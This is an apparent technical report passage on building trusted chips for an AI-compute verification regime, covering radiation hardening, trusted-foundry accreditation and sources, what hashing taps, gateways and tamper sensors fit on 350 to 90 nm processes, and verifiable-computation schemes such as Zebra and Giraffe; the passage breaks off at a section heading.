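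Before it adopted SOI, Sandia protected memory cells by adding resistors, which slow the cell's response so that a brief pulse of charge dies away before the bit can flip. Sandia National Laboratories (2008) reports that preventing all flips this way made circuits unacceptably slow. CMOS7 still uses some of these resistors, but the oxide provides much of the protection.

SOI helps less against a large total dose. Radiation leaves trapped charge that builds up in oxides, and the buried oxide is one more place where it can collect. The charge can open a leak along the bottom of the film, between the transistor's two ends (the source and the drain). Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* describes a transistor, the BUSFET, that deals with this problem. Its shallow source stops short of the buried oxide, so the leak does not connect to it.

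These measures are known as hardening by process because they change the wafer or the way the fab makes the transistors. They need a special production line like Sandia's. The alternative is hardening by design, which any foundry can do on an ordinary commercial process. For example, an engineer can build every critical circuit three times and have the chip use the majority output.

A data-centre device needs very little radiation tolerance. SkyWater, a Minnesota chip foundry, roughly estimates the requirement at more than 300,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) for low Earth orbit, more than 500,000 for deep space and more than a million for strategic systems. A chip in a building absorbs well under one rad a year from natural radiation, so it would take over a million years to reach the strategic dose.

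Cosmic rays produce particles that reach the ground and sometimes flip single bits in chips. One flipped bit in a tap could make an honest prover fail an audit. SOI makes these flips rarer, but error-correcting memory and a duplicate hashing circuit should handle them on ordinary silicon.

Radiation hardening could be more useful against deliberate attack. The prover will have the verifier's devices on its own premises for years, and someone with access to a chip can fire laser pulses at it to flip chosen bits. A laser pulse releases charge in the silicon, much as a particle does, so a circuit that resists particles may also resist lasers to some extent. Engineers would have to test this, since an attacker can aim a laser and keep trying, whereas cosmic rays strike at random.

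Reliability also matters, because a tap in a foreign data centre would be awkward to replace and each breakdown would raise suspicion. Sandia designs its parts to work for decades.

Hardening could also make the chips difficult to export. Sandia marks its CMOS production and design kits as subject to ITAR, the US arms export regulations. Under ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse exports to China, so installing a CMOS7 chip in a Chinese data centre would presumably require an exemption. A treaty could provide one, but American officials might still be reluctant to send a rival the hardened transistors used in US warheads. An unhardened version of the process would avoid some of these difficulties, though Sandia would have to develop and test it.

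### What trust accreditation covers

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the Defense Department, accredits suppliers of sensitive chips. Sandia holds Category 1A accreditation, which covers the design, fabrication, packaging and testing of both classified and unclassified chips. According to the National Academies, the Defense Department requires an accredited supplier for any ASIC custom-made for military use.

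In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Mak (2015) says that the assessors examine the integrity of the people and processes used to design, make and distribute the chips, and that the supplier must obtain security clearances for its site and staff. The programme aims to keep malicious content out of the chips (integrity) and to keep secrets from leaking out of the factory (confidentiality).

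Both aims match what a verification programme would want from its supplier. But accreditation assesses an organisation and does not directly prove anything about an individual chip. A cleared engineer could still insert a Trojan. Someone outside the laboratory could too, because Sandia depends on commercial suppliers. Its design kit runs on software from Cadence, and it buys wafers and machines on the open market. McCormick lists microelectronics that are "impervious to subversion" as a goal of Sandia's research, which suggests that the laboratory does not consider its accreditation enough to guarantee that its chips are secure.

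The accreditation also applies to particular services, so a chip that leaves an accredited fab for packaging elsewhere loses some of its assurance. Category 1A is still good evidence for an American verifier, because a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit a cleared insider or tamper with a commercial tool so that it damaged the right chip without anyone noticing. It would be sensible to also check the chips themselves, for example by comparing a few with the layout under a microscope.

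### How the Pentagon came to depend on one company

Accreditation has not always given the United States a secure supply. In 2004 the Defense Department and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program, which relied on a sole-source contract with IBM. IBM was the only US-based company that could make leading-edge chips (which Mak counts as nodes of 90 nm or less) under trusted conditions. The government could not easily create a second source because a leading-edge fab cost several billion dollars and military orders were too small to influence commercial chipmakers.

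In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, warned that the department had "no overall vision" of its future chip needs and dealt with supply problems only as they came up. The department accredited more companies from 2006 onwards, and by August 2014 it had 63 trusted suppliers besides IBM, 15 of which had fabs. But none of them offered the leading-edge processes that the department needed, and industry officials told GAO that defence contractors hardly used them. The department had planned for sabotage and leaks, but not for IBM, its main supplier, leaving the business.

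In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chipmaking to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an investment company of the Abu Dhabi government. The transfer was complete by July 2015. IBM had agreed to a second ten-year contract only the year before, but the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation, points out that the contract consisted of one-year options. GAO found no near-term alternative to the services IBM had provided.

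The immediate danger passed, and in 2016 the National Academies listed GlobalFoundries among 22 accredited suppliers with full foundry services. But the government still relied on one company for advanced chips. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reports that the government was working with a single GlobalFoundries fab, which could make nothing smaller than 32 nm. The Defense Department was by then developing ways to have classified chips made safely in any foundry, and hoped to use several leading-edge fabs by 2019. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* cites a white paper in which a working group on trusted microelectronics warned that the lack of accredited foundries at advanced nodes could cause a crisis. Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC had such nodes but were outside the programme.

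The Pentagon's shortage was at the leading edge, and the United States had plenty of accredited fabs with older processes. If a tap or a comparison processor can be made with those processes, a verification programme can choose among suppliers and switch if one of them is sold. The programme would face the same shortage as the Pentagon only if the chip needs a recent node.

### The other American sources

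When NNSA looked for alternatives to its ageing silicon line, its analysts found three government-owned fabs besides MESA, all operated by contractors. Two belonged to the federal government and one was a research facility with state funding. One of the three had little capacity, another had never run a full production process, and the last needed upgrades that would probably have cost less than $50 million. Using a government-owned fab outside Sandia was one of the analysts' two preferred options, but NNSA decided to keep its own line after a separate study found that it could last until 2040.

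MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre in Massachusetts, has a more advanced process than Sandia's. It began work on SOI in the mid-1990s for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and later developed a 90 nm radiation-hardened process. The process is "fully depleted", meaning the silicon film is thin enough for the transistor to control all of it, which saves power. MIT News' *Lincoln Lab Transfers Integrated Circuit Process to Industry* (2020) reports that the laboratory was transferring the process to SkyWater, an accredited foundry, as part of a Defense Department investment of up to $170 million.

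DMEA, the accrediting body, also has its own chip line. The Department of Defense presents it as a response to obsolescence, since the military often keeps using a chip long after its manufacturer stops making it. A verification regime that lasted for decades would need the same kind of replacement parts.

SkyWater calls its version of the Lincoln process RH90. It has seven metal layers, and SkyWater describes it as meeting strategic requirements. RH90 may not have reached routine production. According to SkyWater's description, the company is still inviting a limited number of organisations to join an early access programme, and in February Sandia Lab News (2026) still called MESA the country's sole supplier of trusted parts at the strategic level. RH90's readiness hardly matters for a data centre, because SkyWater also has an established 90 nm process with less hardening.

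IonQ, an American quantum computing company, completed its purchase of SkyWater in July 2026, according to Jamison (2026), in *IonQ, Sandia National Laboratories Partner on Quantum Technology Development*. IonQ's earliest quantum computers used parts made by Sandia, and the two signed a research agreement in August. A government customer with a small order should worry about the sale, because IonQ bought the foundry to strengthen its own chipmaking and might one day prefer to use the capacity for quantum hardware. The sale doesn't, however, raise the question of foreign ownership that followed IBM's sale.

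The table compares the five sources. Dates in brackets show the age of information that may have changed.

| Source | Owner | Process | Wafer size | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's MESA (silicon fab) | US government; a Honeywell subsidiary operates it | 350 nm SOI in production; 180 nm not yet qualified for weapons | 200 mm | Category 1A |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Federally funded; MIT operates it | 90 nm SOI | 200 mm | Not specified |
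| DMEA's own line | Defense Department | Not specified | Not specified | DMEA is the accrediting body |
| SkyWater | IonQ, since July 2026 | 90 nm, including a radiation-hardened SOI version | 200 mm | Defense Department accreditation (2020) |
| GlobalFoundries | Foreign-owned (2015) | 32 nm and larger for trusted work (2017) | 200 mm and 300 mm | Full-service trusted foundry (2016) |

An American verification programme that wants secure chips made with older technology therefore has two main options. The government owns MESA and controls every step of production there, at 350 nm now and probably at 180 nm from late 2027. SkyWater offers 90 nm, which commercial chipmakers reached about a decade after 350 nm, but its private owner could change the company's plans. Both options satisfy Cankaya's rule about domestically made chips.

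The government could also split production between fabs. Sandia already designs chips for outside foundries at nodes down to 7 nm, so it could design a fast tap for a commercial fab to make, and make the comparison processor and the tamper sensor at MESA. The tap would then be only as trustworthy as the commercial fab, unless Sandia found a way to check the taps it made.

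## Which functions fit on 350 to 90 nanometre silicon

Whether a device fits on a chip from an old process depends on how many logic gates it needs, how fast they must switch, how much memory it needs, and how quickly data must pass through the chip's pins. At MESA, the tightest of these limits is the data rate through the pins, and the loosest is the number of gates.

### Gates, clocks and memory

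Engineers measure the size of a circuit in gate equivalents, where one gate is a simple two-input circuit of four transistors. *Sandia Rad-Hard, Fast-Turn Structured ASIC* (Ma, Teifel and Flores, 2011) gives 8,000 to 10,000 gates per square millimetre as typical for custom logic in CMOS7, Sandia's 350 nm process. It lists clock speeds of up to 100 MHz for logic divided into short steps, and up to 50 MHz if the circuit also uses memory.

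Commercial processes pack gates more tightly. A 2007 table, *Selection of standard cell library densities*, lists 10,000 to 19,000 gates per square millimetre at 350 nm, 36,000 to 111,000 at 180 nm, and 208,000 to 425,000 at 90 nm. These figures assume the gates fill the whole area, but real layouts leave perhaps a quarter of it empty for wiring. In the same table, shrinking a given set of gates from 350 to 180 nm multiplies its density by 4.7, and shrinking it to 90 nm multiplies it by 19. Scaling CMOS7's density of 9,000 by these ratios gives about 43,000 at 180 nm and 171,000 at 90 nm, which are rough estimates for hardened processes such as Sandia's CMOS8 and SkyWater's RH90. An unhardened commercial chip would probably be somewhat denser.

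Sandia also sells the ViArray, a semi-finished chip whose gates it connects into a customer's circuit with a single custom mask. Sandia National Laboratories' *ViArray Trusted Rad-Hard Structured ASIC* (2019) describes a digital version, Eiger, that is 12 mm square. Eiger has 276,000 gates, 368 kilobits (46 kilobytes) of memory that the circuit can write to, and 239 general-purpose pins.

Sandia once built a larger version, 20 mm square, with 534,000 gates and 18 million transistors. It worked, but Teifel, Flores and colleagues report in *Six Generations of ViArray Rad-Hard Structured ASICs* that Sandia dropped it because of yield and cost. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a bigger die is more likely to contain one. As a cheaper replacement, Sandia was developing a stackable version of Eiger with vertical connections through the silicon. The safer plan is therefore to keep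 a CMOS7 chip to about Eiger's 144 square millimetres and spread anything larger over several chips.

Other radiation-hardened processes can fit much larger circuits on a chip. In *Rad-Hard Structured ASIC Body of Knowledge*, a comparison written for NASA, Heidecker (2013) found that Honeywell's 150 nm process could put more than 15 million gates and up to 1,000 signal pins on one chip. Heidecker judged Sandia's chips to be several generations behind Honeywell's.

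### Hashing a 100-gigabit link

SHA-256 puts each 512-bit block through 64 rounds of mixing, so a circuit that completes one round per clock cycle handles 8 bits per cycle, or 0.8 gigabits a second at 100 MHz. Keeping up with a 100-gigabit link takes 125 copies of this circuit, known as cores. In practice, loading a block and finishing the hash take a few more cycles. Guo, Srivastav and colleagues built and measured a SHA-256 core that takes 68 cycles per block (*ASIC Implementations of Five SHA-3 Finalists*), and at that rate the link needs 133 cores.

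SHA3-256 takes in 1,088 bits at a time and mixes them in 24 rounds. At one round per cycle, a core handles about 45 bits per cycle, or 4.5 gigabits a second at 100 MHz, so 23 cores are enough for 100 gigabits a second. Each core is about twice as large as a SHA-256 core, but still processes almost three times as much data per gate. Guo and colleagues' chip, made on a commercial 130 nm process, used the equivalent of 21,670 gates for SHA-256 and 42,490 for Keccak, the algorithm that became SHA-3.

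The cores can share the work only if they hash separate messages. SHA-256 starts each block from the result of the previous block, so a second core can't begin halfway through a message, and SHA-3 has the same restriction. But a tap hashes traffic in groups of packets, and each group can be hashed independently. Suppose each group has 100 packets of 250 bytes. At 100 gigabits a second, a group arrives every 2 microseconds, and a SHA-256 core needs 250 microseconds to hash it. If 125 cores take groups in turn, the first core finishes just as the 126th group arrives.

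This arrangement needs a lot of memory, because most of each group has to wait while its core hashes the beginning. With 125 cores, about 1.6 megabytes would be waiting at any time. The tap can avoid this by assigning packets to the cores in rotation, so that core 1 hashes packets 1, 126, 251 and so on as one group. Each core then has to hold only one or two packets. For packets of up to 1,500 bytes, 23 SHA-3 cores would need 35 to 70 kilobytes, close to the amount of memory Eiger has. The prover would have to know the assignment rule to rebuild the groups for an audit.

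The table below converts the core counts to chip area, using Guo and colleagues' gate counts and the densities above. The 200 MHz clock at 180 nm is based on NNSA's expectation that CMOS8 will be about twice as fast as CMOS7. The 300 MHz clock at 90 nm is a cautious guess.

| | 350 nm | 180 nm | 90 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed clock | 100 MHz | 200 MHz | 300 MHz |
| Assumed gates per mm² | 9,000 | 43,000 | 171,000 |
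| Area of one SHA-256 core | 2.4 mm² | 0.5 mm² | 0.13 mm² |
| SHA-256 cores for 100 Gb/s | 125 | 63 | 42 |
| Their total area | 300 mm² | 32 mm² | 5 mm² |
| Area of one SHA3-256 core | 4.7 mm² | 1.0 mm² | 0.25 mm² |
| SHA3-256 cores for 100 Gb/s | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| Their total area | 109 mm² | 12 mm² | 2 mm² |

Published designs suggest that these estimates are reasonable for the newer nodes. *Custom ASIC Design for SHA-256 Using Open-Source Tools* (Franck, Ginja and colleagues, 2023) lists a 180 nm SHA-256 core from 2009 that runs at 208 MHz and occupies 0.21 square millimetres. About 62 of these cores would handle the link and occupy 13 square millimetres, less than half the table's figure for a hardened process. TU Graz's *SHA-3 Hardware Implementations* includes a 180 nm Keccak core that reaches 21 gigabits a second at 488 MHz, so five would be enough. At 90 nm, the University of Electro-Communications'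 *SHA-3 FPGA Implementation* lists clock speeds of 117 to 735 MHz for its SHA-256 core, depending on how strongly the design software optimises for speed. Its Keccak core reaches 781 MHz.

Many such figures are estimates from design software, and wiring makes the finished chip slower. When Guo and colleagues laid out their own circuits, the ratio of speed to area fell by almost half on average. Their finished Keccak core still reached 10.7 gigabits a second at 250 MHz. Ten copies would be fast enough for the link and would occupy about 2.4 square millimetres at 130 nm.

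The figures in the 350 nm column are less certain because Sandia's 100 MHz applies to logic in short steps, while each SHA-256 round contains a chain of additions that must finish before the next round can start. Franck and colleagues' own SHA-256 design, for SkyWater's newer 130 nm process, reaches only 98 MHz. At 50 MHz, a CMOS7 tap would need 250 SHA-256 cores and 600 square millimetres. SHA-3 uses simple operations on individual bits instead of addition, so it has a better chance of reaching 100 MHz. Even at 50 MHz, 45 SHA-3 cores would take up 212 square millimetres, which could be split between two chips. A designer working with old silicon should therefore choose SHA-3.

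### One pod, or one capped rack

The tap is much easier to build for a single pod, at 0.77 gigabits a second. One SHA-3 core clocked at 17 MHz can keep up. It takes 4.7 square millimetres of custom CMOS7, or about 15% of the gates on an Eiger chip. That leaves ample room to recognise packet headers and sign the hashes, though the room needed for signing depends on the signature algorithm. A SHA-256 core like Guo and colleagues' would have to run at 102 MHz, slightly above Sandia's normal limit, so a SHA-256 tap would need two cores.

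An interlock on a capped link needs even less. A cap of 10 megabytes (80 megabits) a second for a rack would be eight times the highest limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest. One SHA-256 core handles that rate at 10 MHz, and one SHA-3 core at less than 2 MHz.

Published 350 nm hash cores can be compared with this, although they use other candidates from the competition that produced SHA-3. TU Graz lists a compact version of one candidate, Grøstl, that processes 146 megabits a second with 14,620 gates at 56 MHz. Compact versions of two others, BLAKE and Skein, process only 15 and 20 megabits a second, which would be enough for a cap of 10 megabits but not for one of 80. Their designers wanted the smallest possible circuit, but circuits on CMOS7 don't need to be that small.

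The interlock may also have to encrypt its records. TU Graz's list has no cores for AES, the standard cipher, but it includes SHAvite-3, a hash function built from AES rounds. A 180 nm version with four such rounds has 59,000 gates and runs at 89 MHz, which suggests about 15,000 gates per round. AES with a 256-bit key puts each 128-bit block through 14 rounds, so a single-round circuit at 89 MHz would encrypt about 0.8 gigabits a second. Even at half that speed, on 350 nm silicon, it would be five times as fast as the capped link.

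### Getting the bits onto the chip

A 100-gigabit link usually arrives as four lanes of 25 gigabits a second or a single lane of 100. At 25 gigabits a second, each bit lasts 40 picoseconds, so 250 bits go by during one tick of a 100 MHz clock. A light detector first turns the signal into a weak current, and an amplifier turns the current into a usable voltage. Another circuit recovers the sender's timing from the signal and samples each bit at the right moment. A deserialiser then spreads the bits over many slower wires. Ordinary logic can find the packets only after these steps. A 100-gigabit lane is harder still, because it normally uses four signal levels instead of two and relies on error correction to fix frequent misreadings.

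Few published sources indicate how fast a receiver each node allows. Pacific MicroCHIP Corp. (2014) describes a 32-gigabit serialiser, which does the reverse of a deserialiser, in 45 nm silicon-on-insulator. Mobility Engineering's *Radiation-Hardened ASICs* reports that gates in a hardened 130 nm process from Aeroflex can switch up to 5 billion times a second. Heidecker lists 90 nm chips from Triad, another supplier, with up to 16 serial transceivers, but gives no speed. Commercial chips of about that generation reached 10 gigabits a second per lane. SkyWater's hardened 90 nm process might reach a similar speed, but SkyWater lists no inductors among its options, and designers often use them in fast amplifiers and clocks. A 25-gigabit receiver made only from CMOS looks infeasible at 350 and 180 nm and would be a research project at 90 nm.

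The pins are a separate problem, because even if another chip did all the fast work, it would have to pass 100 gigabits a second to the hashing chip over slower wires. Eiger's general-purpose pins are compatible with PCI, an old standard for connecting computer parts that ran at up to 66 MHz. At that rate, all 239 pins would carry less than 16 gigabits a second. Eiger also has eight pairs of faster pins, but these would probably add only a few gigabits a second. A 100-gigabit tap made of Eiger chips would need about four chips to have enough gates, but six or seven to have enough pins. A custom CMOS7 chip could have more pins, and one with 1,000, like Honeywell's, could take in the whole stream at 100 megabits a second per pin.

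The treaty could also specify a slower link. With packet headers, a pod's traffic would roughly fill one gigabit Ethernet line, so two lines would carry it comfortably. By the late 1990s, university groups had CMOS links running at several gigabits a second on processes older than 350 nm, so a gigabit receiver in CMOS7 looks possible, though it would be a new design. After the receiver, 32 pins at 24 MHz could carry the pod's traffic. Loading a one-terabyte model over a gigabit line would take more than two hours, which is less convenient for the operator but much faster than the nine days it would take under a 10-megabit cap.

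### What MESA's other production lines could add

A coarse process can produce fast circuits if it includes transistors faster than ordinary CMOS. The proceedings of AMICSA (2016), a conference on chips for space, describe a laser driver and receiver amplifier that handle 25 gigabits a second per channel. The designers used a 250 nm process that puts silicon-germanium bipolar transistors next to ordinary CMOS.

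MESA's compound-semiconductor fab makes similar transistors from gallium arsenide. Sandia National Laboratories' *Capabilities Overview* lists them alongside amplifiers and reports that Sandia can bond optical parts directly to CMOS chips. The fab is also a production line. Sanchez and Molley count more than 150,000 deliveries of hardened compound-semiconductor parts, compared with more than 30,000 of hardened ASICs. With the germanium detector described earlier, MESA seems to have what it needs to make both the detector and the amplifier.

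The rest of the receiver is harder. Sanchez and Molley describe Sandia's gallium arsenide circuits as small-scale, which usually means a few dozen gates at most. A circuit that recovers the timing and splits a 25-gigabit lane across slower wires needs far more gates. Sandia also offers its photonics help only up to technology readiness level 6, a prototype that works in a realistic setting. MESA could probably demonstrate a 25-gigabit front end after a few years of development, but making hundreds would be a separate project.

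Passive optical parts are much easier to make. A splitter works at any data rate because nothing in it has to switch. Cankaya and colleagues propose making one either by melting two glass fibres together or by patterning light-guiding channels on a chip. MESA already makes such channels from silicon, silicon oxide and silicon nitride, and its lithography can print details down to 110 nm, which is much smaller than a splitter's features typically are. But using MESA for splitters would be a waste, because the melted-fibre kind is cheap, has no electronics to hide a Trojan in, and doesn't need a chip fab.

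### Large memories, and re-running the model

The gateway is the only small device that needs a lot of memory. A pod's gateway has to hold almost a megabyte of delayed packets. Sandia National Laboratories' *CMOS7 Memory IP* (2013) lists blocks of up to 131,072 words of 32 bits, or half a megabyte, with an access time of about 40 nanoseconds. One block of that size can read or write 0.8 gigabits a second. The gateway writes and reads every bit once, for a total of 1.54 gigabits a second, so two blocks would be just about large and fast enough.

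Each memory block needs about 25 million transistors at the usual six per bit, more than Sandia's abandoned 20 mm chip had. Memory packs more tightly than logic, but each block might still fill most of a die. The table of connections needs another 200 kilobytes per thousand connections. A CMOS7 gateway would therefore take three or more chips and would be only just fast enough. At 180 nm, all of this memory should fit on one chip of moderate size.

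On a full 100-gigabit link, the buffer grows to 125 megabytes, or a billion bits, which would take 238 of Sandia's largest blocks. Even at 90 nm, where a bit takes up about one square micron, the buffer would cover 1,000 square millimetres, more than a chipmaker can print in a single exposure. The designer would have to use commercial memory chips. This doesn't weaken security in Cankaya and colleagues' design, because neither party relies on the gateway's packet-cleaning hardware being trustworthy.

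Re-running an AI model is not feasible on any of these nodes. If a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a total takes 4,000 gates, an Eiger-sized die filled with custom CMOS7 logic would hold about 320 such circuits. At 100 MHz, they would perform about 65 billion operations a second. Nvidia's H100 performs about a thousand trillion, so matching it would take about 15,000 dies, not counting memory for the model. A 90 nm process with 19 times the density and three times the clock speed would still need about 270 dies per GPU.

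By the same arithmetic, the ambitious version of the guarantee processor would not fit. It would recheck part of an AI chip's work and need something like a billion transistors, but the 20 mm chip, scaled up by density, would have only about 340 million at 90 nm. A minimal version such as Ansari's licence-checking block would fit, because its 40,000 transistors (about 10,000 gates) would take up roughly one square millimetre of CMOS7. It could permit or block an AI chip through a slow control line, but could not inspect the 800 gigabits a second that pass through the chip's network card.

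### Comparing answers, keeping keys and sensing tampering

The comparison processor fits easily. A million answers a day is one every 86 milliseconds, and one SHA-256 core at 50 MHz hashes a 250-kilobyte answer in 5 milliseconds. Comparing the claimed answer with the replayed one is even faster. The processor can compare the two word by word as they arrive and record the first difference, so it doesn't need to store both. If the designer prefers to store an answer, it fits in one of Sandia's half-megabyte memory blocks. A small microcontroller to read file headers and check signatures would fit on the same chip, since simple ones need only tens of thousands of gates.

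Tamper sensing suits MESA even better. The mixed-signal version of the ViArray, called Whistler, already has most of the electronics that a tamper sensor needs. It has 138,000 gates, 64 comparators, eight analogue-to-digital converters, two temperature sensors, several monitors for current and supply voltage, and a recorder for brief electrical events. An enclosure might contain a mesh of fine wires, with a comparator on each wire to detect a cut or a short circuit. The temperature sensors could detect an attacker freezing the chip to make its memory keep its contents after the power goes off. The recorder could save the waveform of a disturbance, so that inspectors could tell whether drilling or lightning caused it.

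A 256-bit key needs only 256 memory cells, and a battery-powered chip can erase it by cutting power to those cells. Permanent storage is harder. The ViArray's read-only memory gets its contents from the mask, so every chip made with the same mask would have the same key. SkyWater lists one-time programmable memory for its 90 nm process as still in development. For now, a government could load each chip's key at installation and use the battery to preserve it.

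Low leakage is an advantage for a tamper chip, which has to last for years, and Sandia National Laboratories gives it as one of the reasons for staying at 350 nm. Guo and colleagues' 130 nm test chip, only 5 square millimetres in area, used 1.9 milliwatts when idle, enough to drain a lithium AA battery in about three months. The designers of a tamper chip therefore need a process that leaks very little, or at least a way to disconnect unused circuits, which the ViArray provides.

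### Power, and errors that look like cheating

Older transistors use more energy each time they switch, mainly because they run at a higher voltage. onsemi, a chipmaker, gives about 0.6 microwatts per gate per megahertz for a process that, like CMOS7, runs at 3.3 volts. Aeroflex's 130 nm process runs at 1.2 volts and uses 0.015 microwatts, a fortieth as much. Silicon-on-insulator reduces this difference a little. Design & Reuse's *SOI eases radiation-hardened ASIC designs* reports that it uses up to 30% less power than ordinary silicon of the same feature size.

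Guo and colleagues measured 9 millijoules per gigabit for Keccak hashing at 130 nm, or 0.9 watts for a 100-gigabit link. A chip that used forty times as much, 36 watts, would need a heat sink, but that is little compared with the 180 kilowatts used by a pod of 256 GPUs at 700 watts each. At a pod's real traffic rate, the hashing core would use about 0.3 watts. Power use is therefore a reason to avoid old nodes only for the devices that run on batteries.

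The case for radiation hardening is also weak. A common rule of thumb for unhardened memory at sea level is 1,000 flipped bits per megabit every billion hours. At that rate, a pod's tap with 4 kilobytes of memory would have one flipped bit in about 3,500 years, and the 800 or so taps at a site with 200,000 GPUs would together have one every four or five years. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, based on Meta's experience of training Llama 3, that such a site would have about 96 unexpected GPU failures a day.

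Most flips would do little harm. A flip while the tap is hashing spoils one hash, and the prover would fail an audit only if the verifier picked that hash. The prover also recomputes every hash from its own copy, so it would notice the mismatch at once and could report it before anyone suspected cheating. The parties would only need to agree in advance on how to record such faults.

Bit flips are more serious in an FPGA, which stores its circuit in memory. A flip there can change the circuit and make every hash wrong until someone reloads its configuration file. An ASIC avoids this problem even without hardening, because its circuit is fixed in metal. Sandia offers some CMOS7 memories without the resistors that prevent flips but slow the memory down. A verification chip could reasonably use these memories with error-correcting codes.

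### Which device fits which node

CMOS7 is good enough for a programme that puts its taps on pods, limits the pods' outside links to about a gigabit a second, and needs interlocks only on those capped links. It can also produce the comparison processors and tamper sensors. Moving to 180 nm mainly makes the gateway practical and gives the other devices more margin. Moving on to 90 nm adds less than one might expect, because it still can't handle the fastest links or the AI calculations.

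| Device | 350 nm (MESA now) | 180 nm (MESA's next process) | 90 nm (SkyWater) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing tap on a pod's gigabit links | Yes, with a newly designed receiver | Yes | Yes |
| Hashing tap on a 100 Gb/s link | Hashing fits on one or two chips; receiver does not | Hashing fits easily; receiver does not | Hashing fits easily; receiver would be a research project |
| Gateway for a pod | Barely, on three or more chips | Yes | Yes |
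| Gateway for a 100 Gb/s link | No | Only with outside memory and transceivers | Only with outside memory and probably outside transceivers |
| Interlock on a slow, capped link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interlock on a 100 Gb/s link | No, for lack of a receiver | No, for lack of a receiver | Only with an outside or experimental receiver |
| Comparison processor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee processor | Licence check only | Licence check only | Licence check and encryption, but no rechecking of AI work |
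| Tamper sensor and key storage | Yes, and probably the best choice | Yes | Yes, if leakage is low enough for a battery |
| Re-running AI models | No | No | No |

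## Using a slow trusted chip to check a fast untrusted one

Matching one Nvidia H100 would take about 15,000 dies of 350 nm silicon, so a chip from MESA can't re-run an AI model. But checking an answer can take much less computation than producing it. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each takes a trillion multiplications by the usual method. To check a claimed product, one can multiply it by a random column of 10,000 numbers, then multiply the second matrix by the same column and the first matrix by the result. The first and last results should match. This takes only 300 million multiplications, and a wrong product almost never passes. Most of the computation in AI models is matrix multiplication, so it may be possible to run it on a modern untrusted chip and check it with a slow trusted one.

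### A fast chip that proves its answers

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald et al., 2016) describes a scheme for a government that can make chips at home only on an old process. Its example is India, whose domestic technology was then at 800 nm, 25 years behind the best and about 100 million times worse by the product of chip area and energy use. In the scheme, the government designs two chips. An untrusted foundry makes the proving chip on an advanced process, and a trusted foundry makes the checking chip on an old one. A trusted integrator then stacks the two in one package, where the proving chip connects only to the checking chip.

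In the system that Wahby and colleagues call Zebra, the proving chip returns an output for each input and then responds to queries about how it computed that output. If the output is correct and the proving chip follows the protocol, the checking chip always accepts. If the output is wrong, the checking chip rejects it with near certainty, whatever the foundry did to the proving chip. Testing and inspection can't offer this guarantee because they depend on finding the Trojan, while Zebra only has to detect when a Trojan changes a result.

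### How the questioning works

The protocol treats a computation as a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers so that each layer uses only the results of the layer before. All the numbers are remainders after division by a large prime. The checking chip must check the outputs without computing the layers itself.

It relies on a property of polynomials. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing their heights at a random position almost always shows that they differ. Polynomials in many variables behave similarly. The values in one layer of the circuit define such a polynomial, and changing even one value changes the polynomial almost everywhere. The exchange goes like this:

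1. The checking chip turns the claimed outputs into a polynomial and works out its value at a random point.
2. That value should equal a very large sum over the values in the layer before, and the proving chip has to justify the sum. In each round it sends a short polynomial, the checking chip replies with a random number, and the number of terms left in the sum halves.
3. For a layer of 16,384 gates, 28 rounds reduce the claim about the sum to a claim about the earlier layer's polynomial at a new random point.
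4. The chips repeat this for each layer until the claim concerns the inputs. The checking chip already has the inputs, so it can work out the right value and compare.

If a proving chip gives a false output, it must also make a false claim about each earlier layer, back to the inputs, where the checking chip detects the error. The error goes undetected only if one of the random numbers is a point where a true and a false polynomial agree. For 20 layers of 16,384 gates and a prime of about 2^61, the formula in *Verifiable ASICs* gives a chance of this below one in a quadrillion, however powerful the proving chip is.

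### When the pair beats the old chip alone

Wahby and colleagues paired a 350 nm checking chip with a 7 nm proving chip. MESA's current node is also 350 nm. They compared this pair with a single 350 nm chip that does the whole computation. They did not manufacture the chips, so the results come from simulated circuits and a cost model.

In their cost model, computing the 20-layer circuit directly takes about 164,000 multiplications if half the gates are multipliers. The checking chip needs about 100,000, nearly all to process the inputs and outputs. Each extra layer adds 8,192 multiplications to the direct computation but only about 100 to the check, so the saving is small for short computations and grows for longer ones.

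One test computation was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. The pair roughly broke even at 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger transforms. Another was point multiplication on Curve25519, an elliptic curve used in encryption, where the pair did about twice as well when it ran several hundred at once. In general, the pair did better only if the trusted process was more than a decade behind the untrusted one and the computation had tens of thousands of operations. MESA's process is easily old enough to meet the first condition.

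The old checking chip still used most of the energy, about 17 millijoules for a transform of 8,192 points, compared with about 0.2 for the proving chip. Together the two chips drew 133 watts. Running the computation on the 7 nm process without a proof would have used orders of magnitude less energy.

Zebra also doesn't count the work of preparing the checking chip's questions, which is about as much as the computation itself. Its design assumes that someone trustworthy prepares them elsewhere and delivers them on encrypted hard drives. At 10,000 computations a second, a 10-terabyte drive would last a day. A follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), calls this assumption "preposterous". Its new system, Giraffe, includes proving, checking and preparation in the operator's total work. Giraffe runs many copies of the same computation on different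 inputs, and the copies share one preparation.

Giraffe breaks even on energy at about 30 copies, almost regardless of the size of each copy. With more copies, it uses a third to a fifth of the energy that the old chip would use alone, though it does less well when the cost of making the chips is included. Giraffe can also split a program and send only the suitable parts to the fast chip, which let it handle an image-matching task that was unsuitable as a whole.

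### Proofs for neural networks

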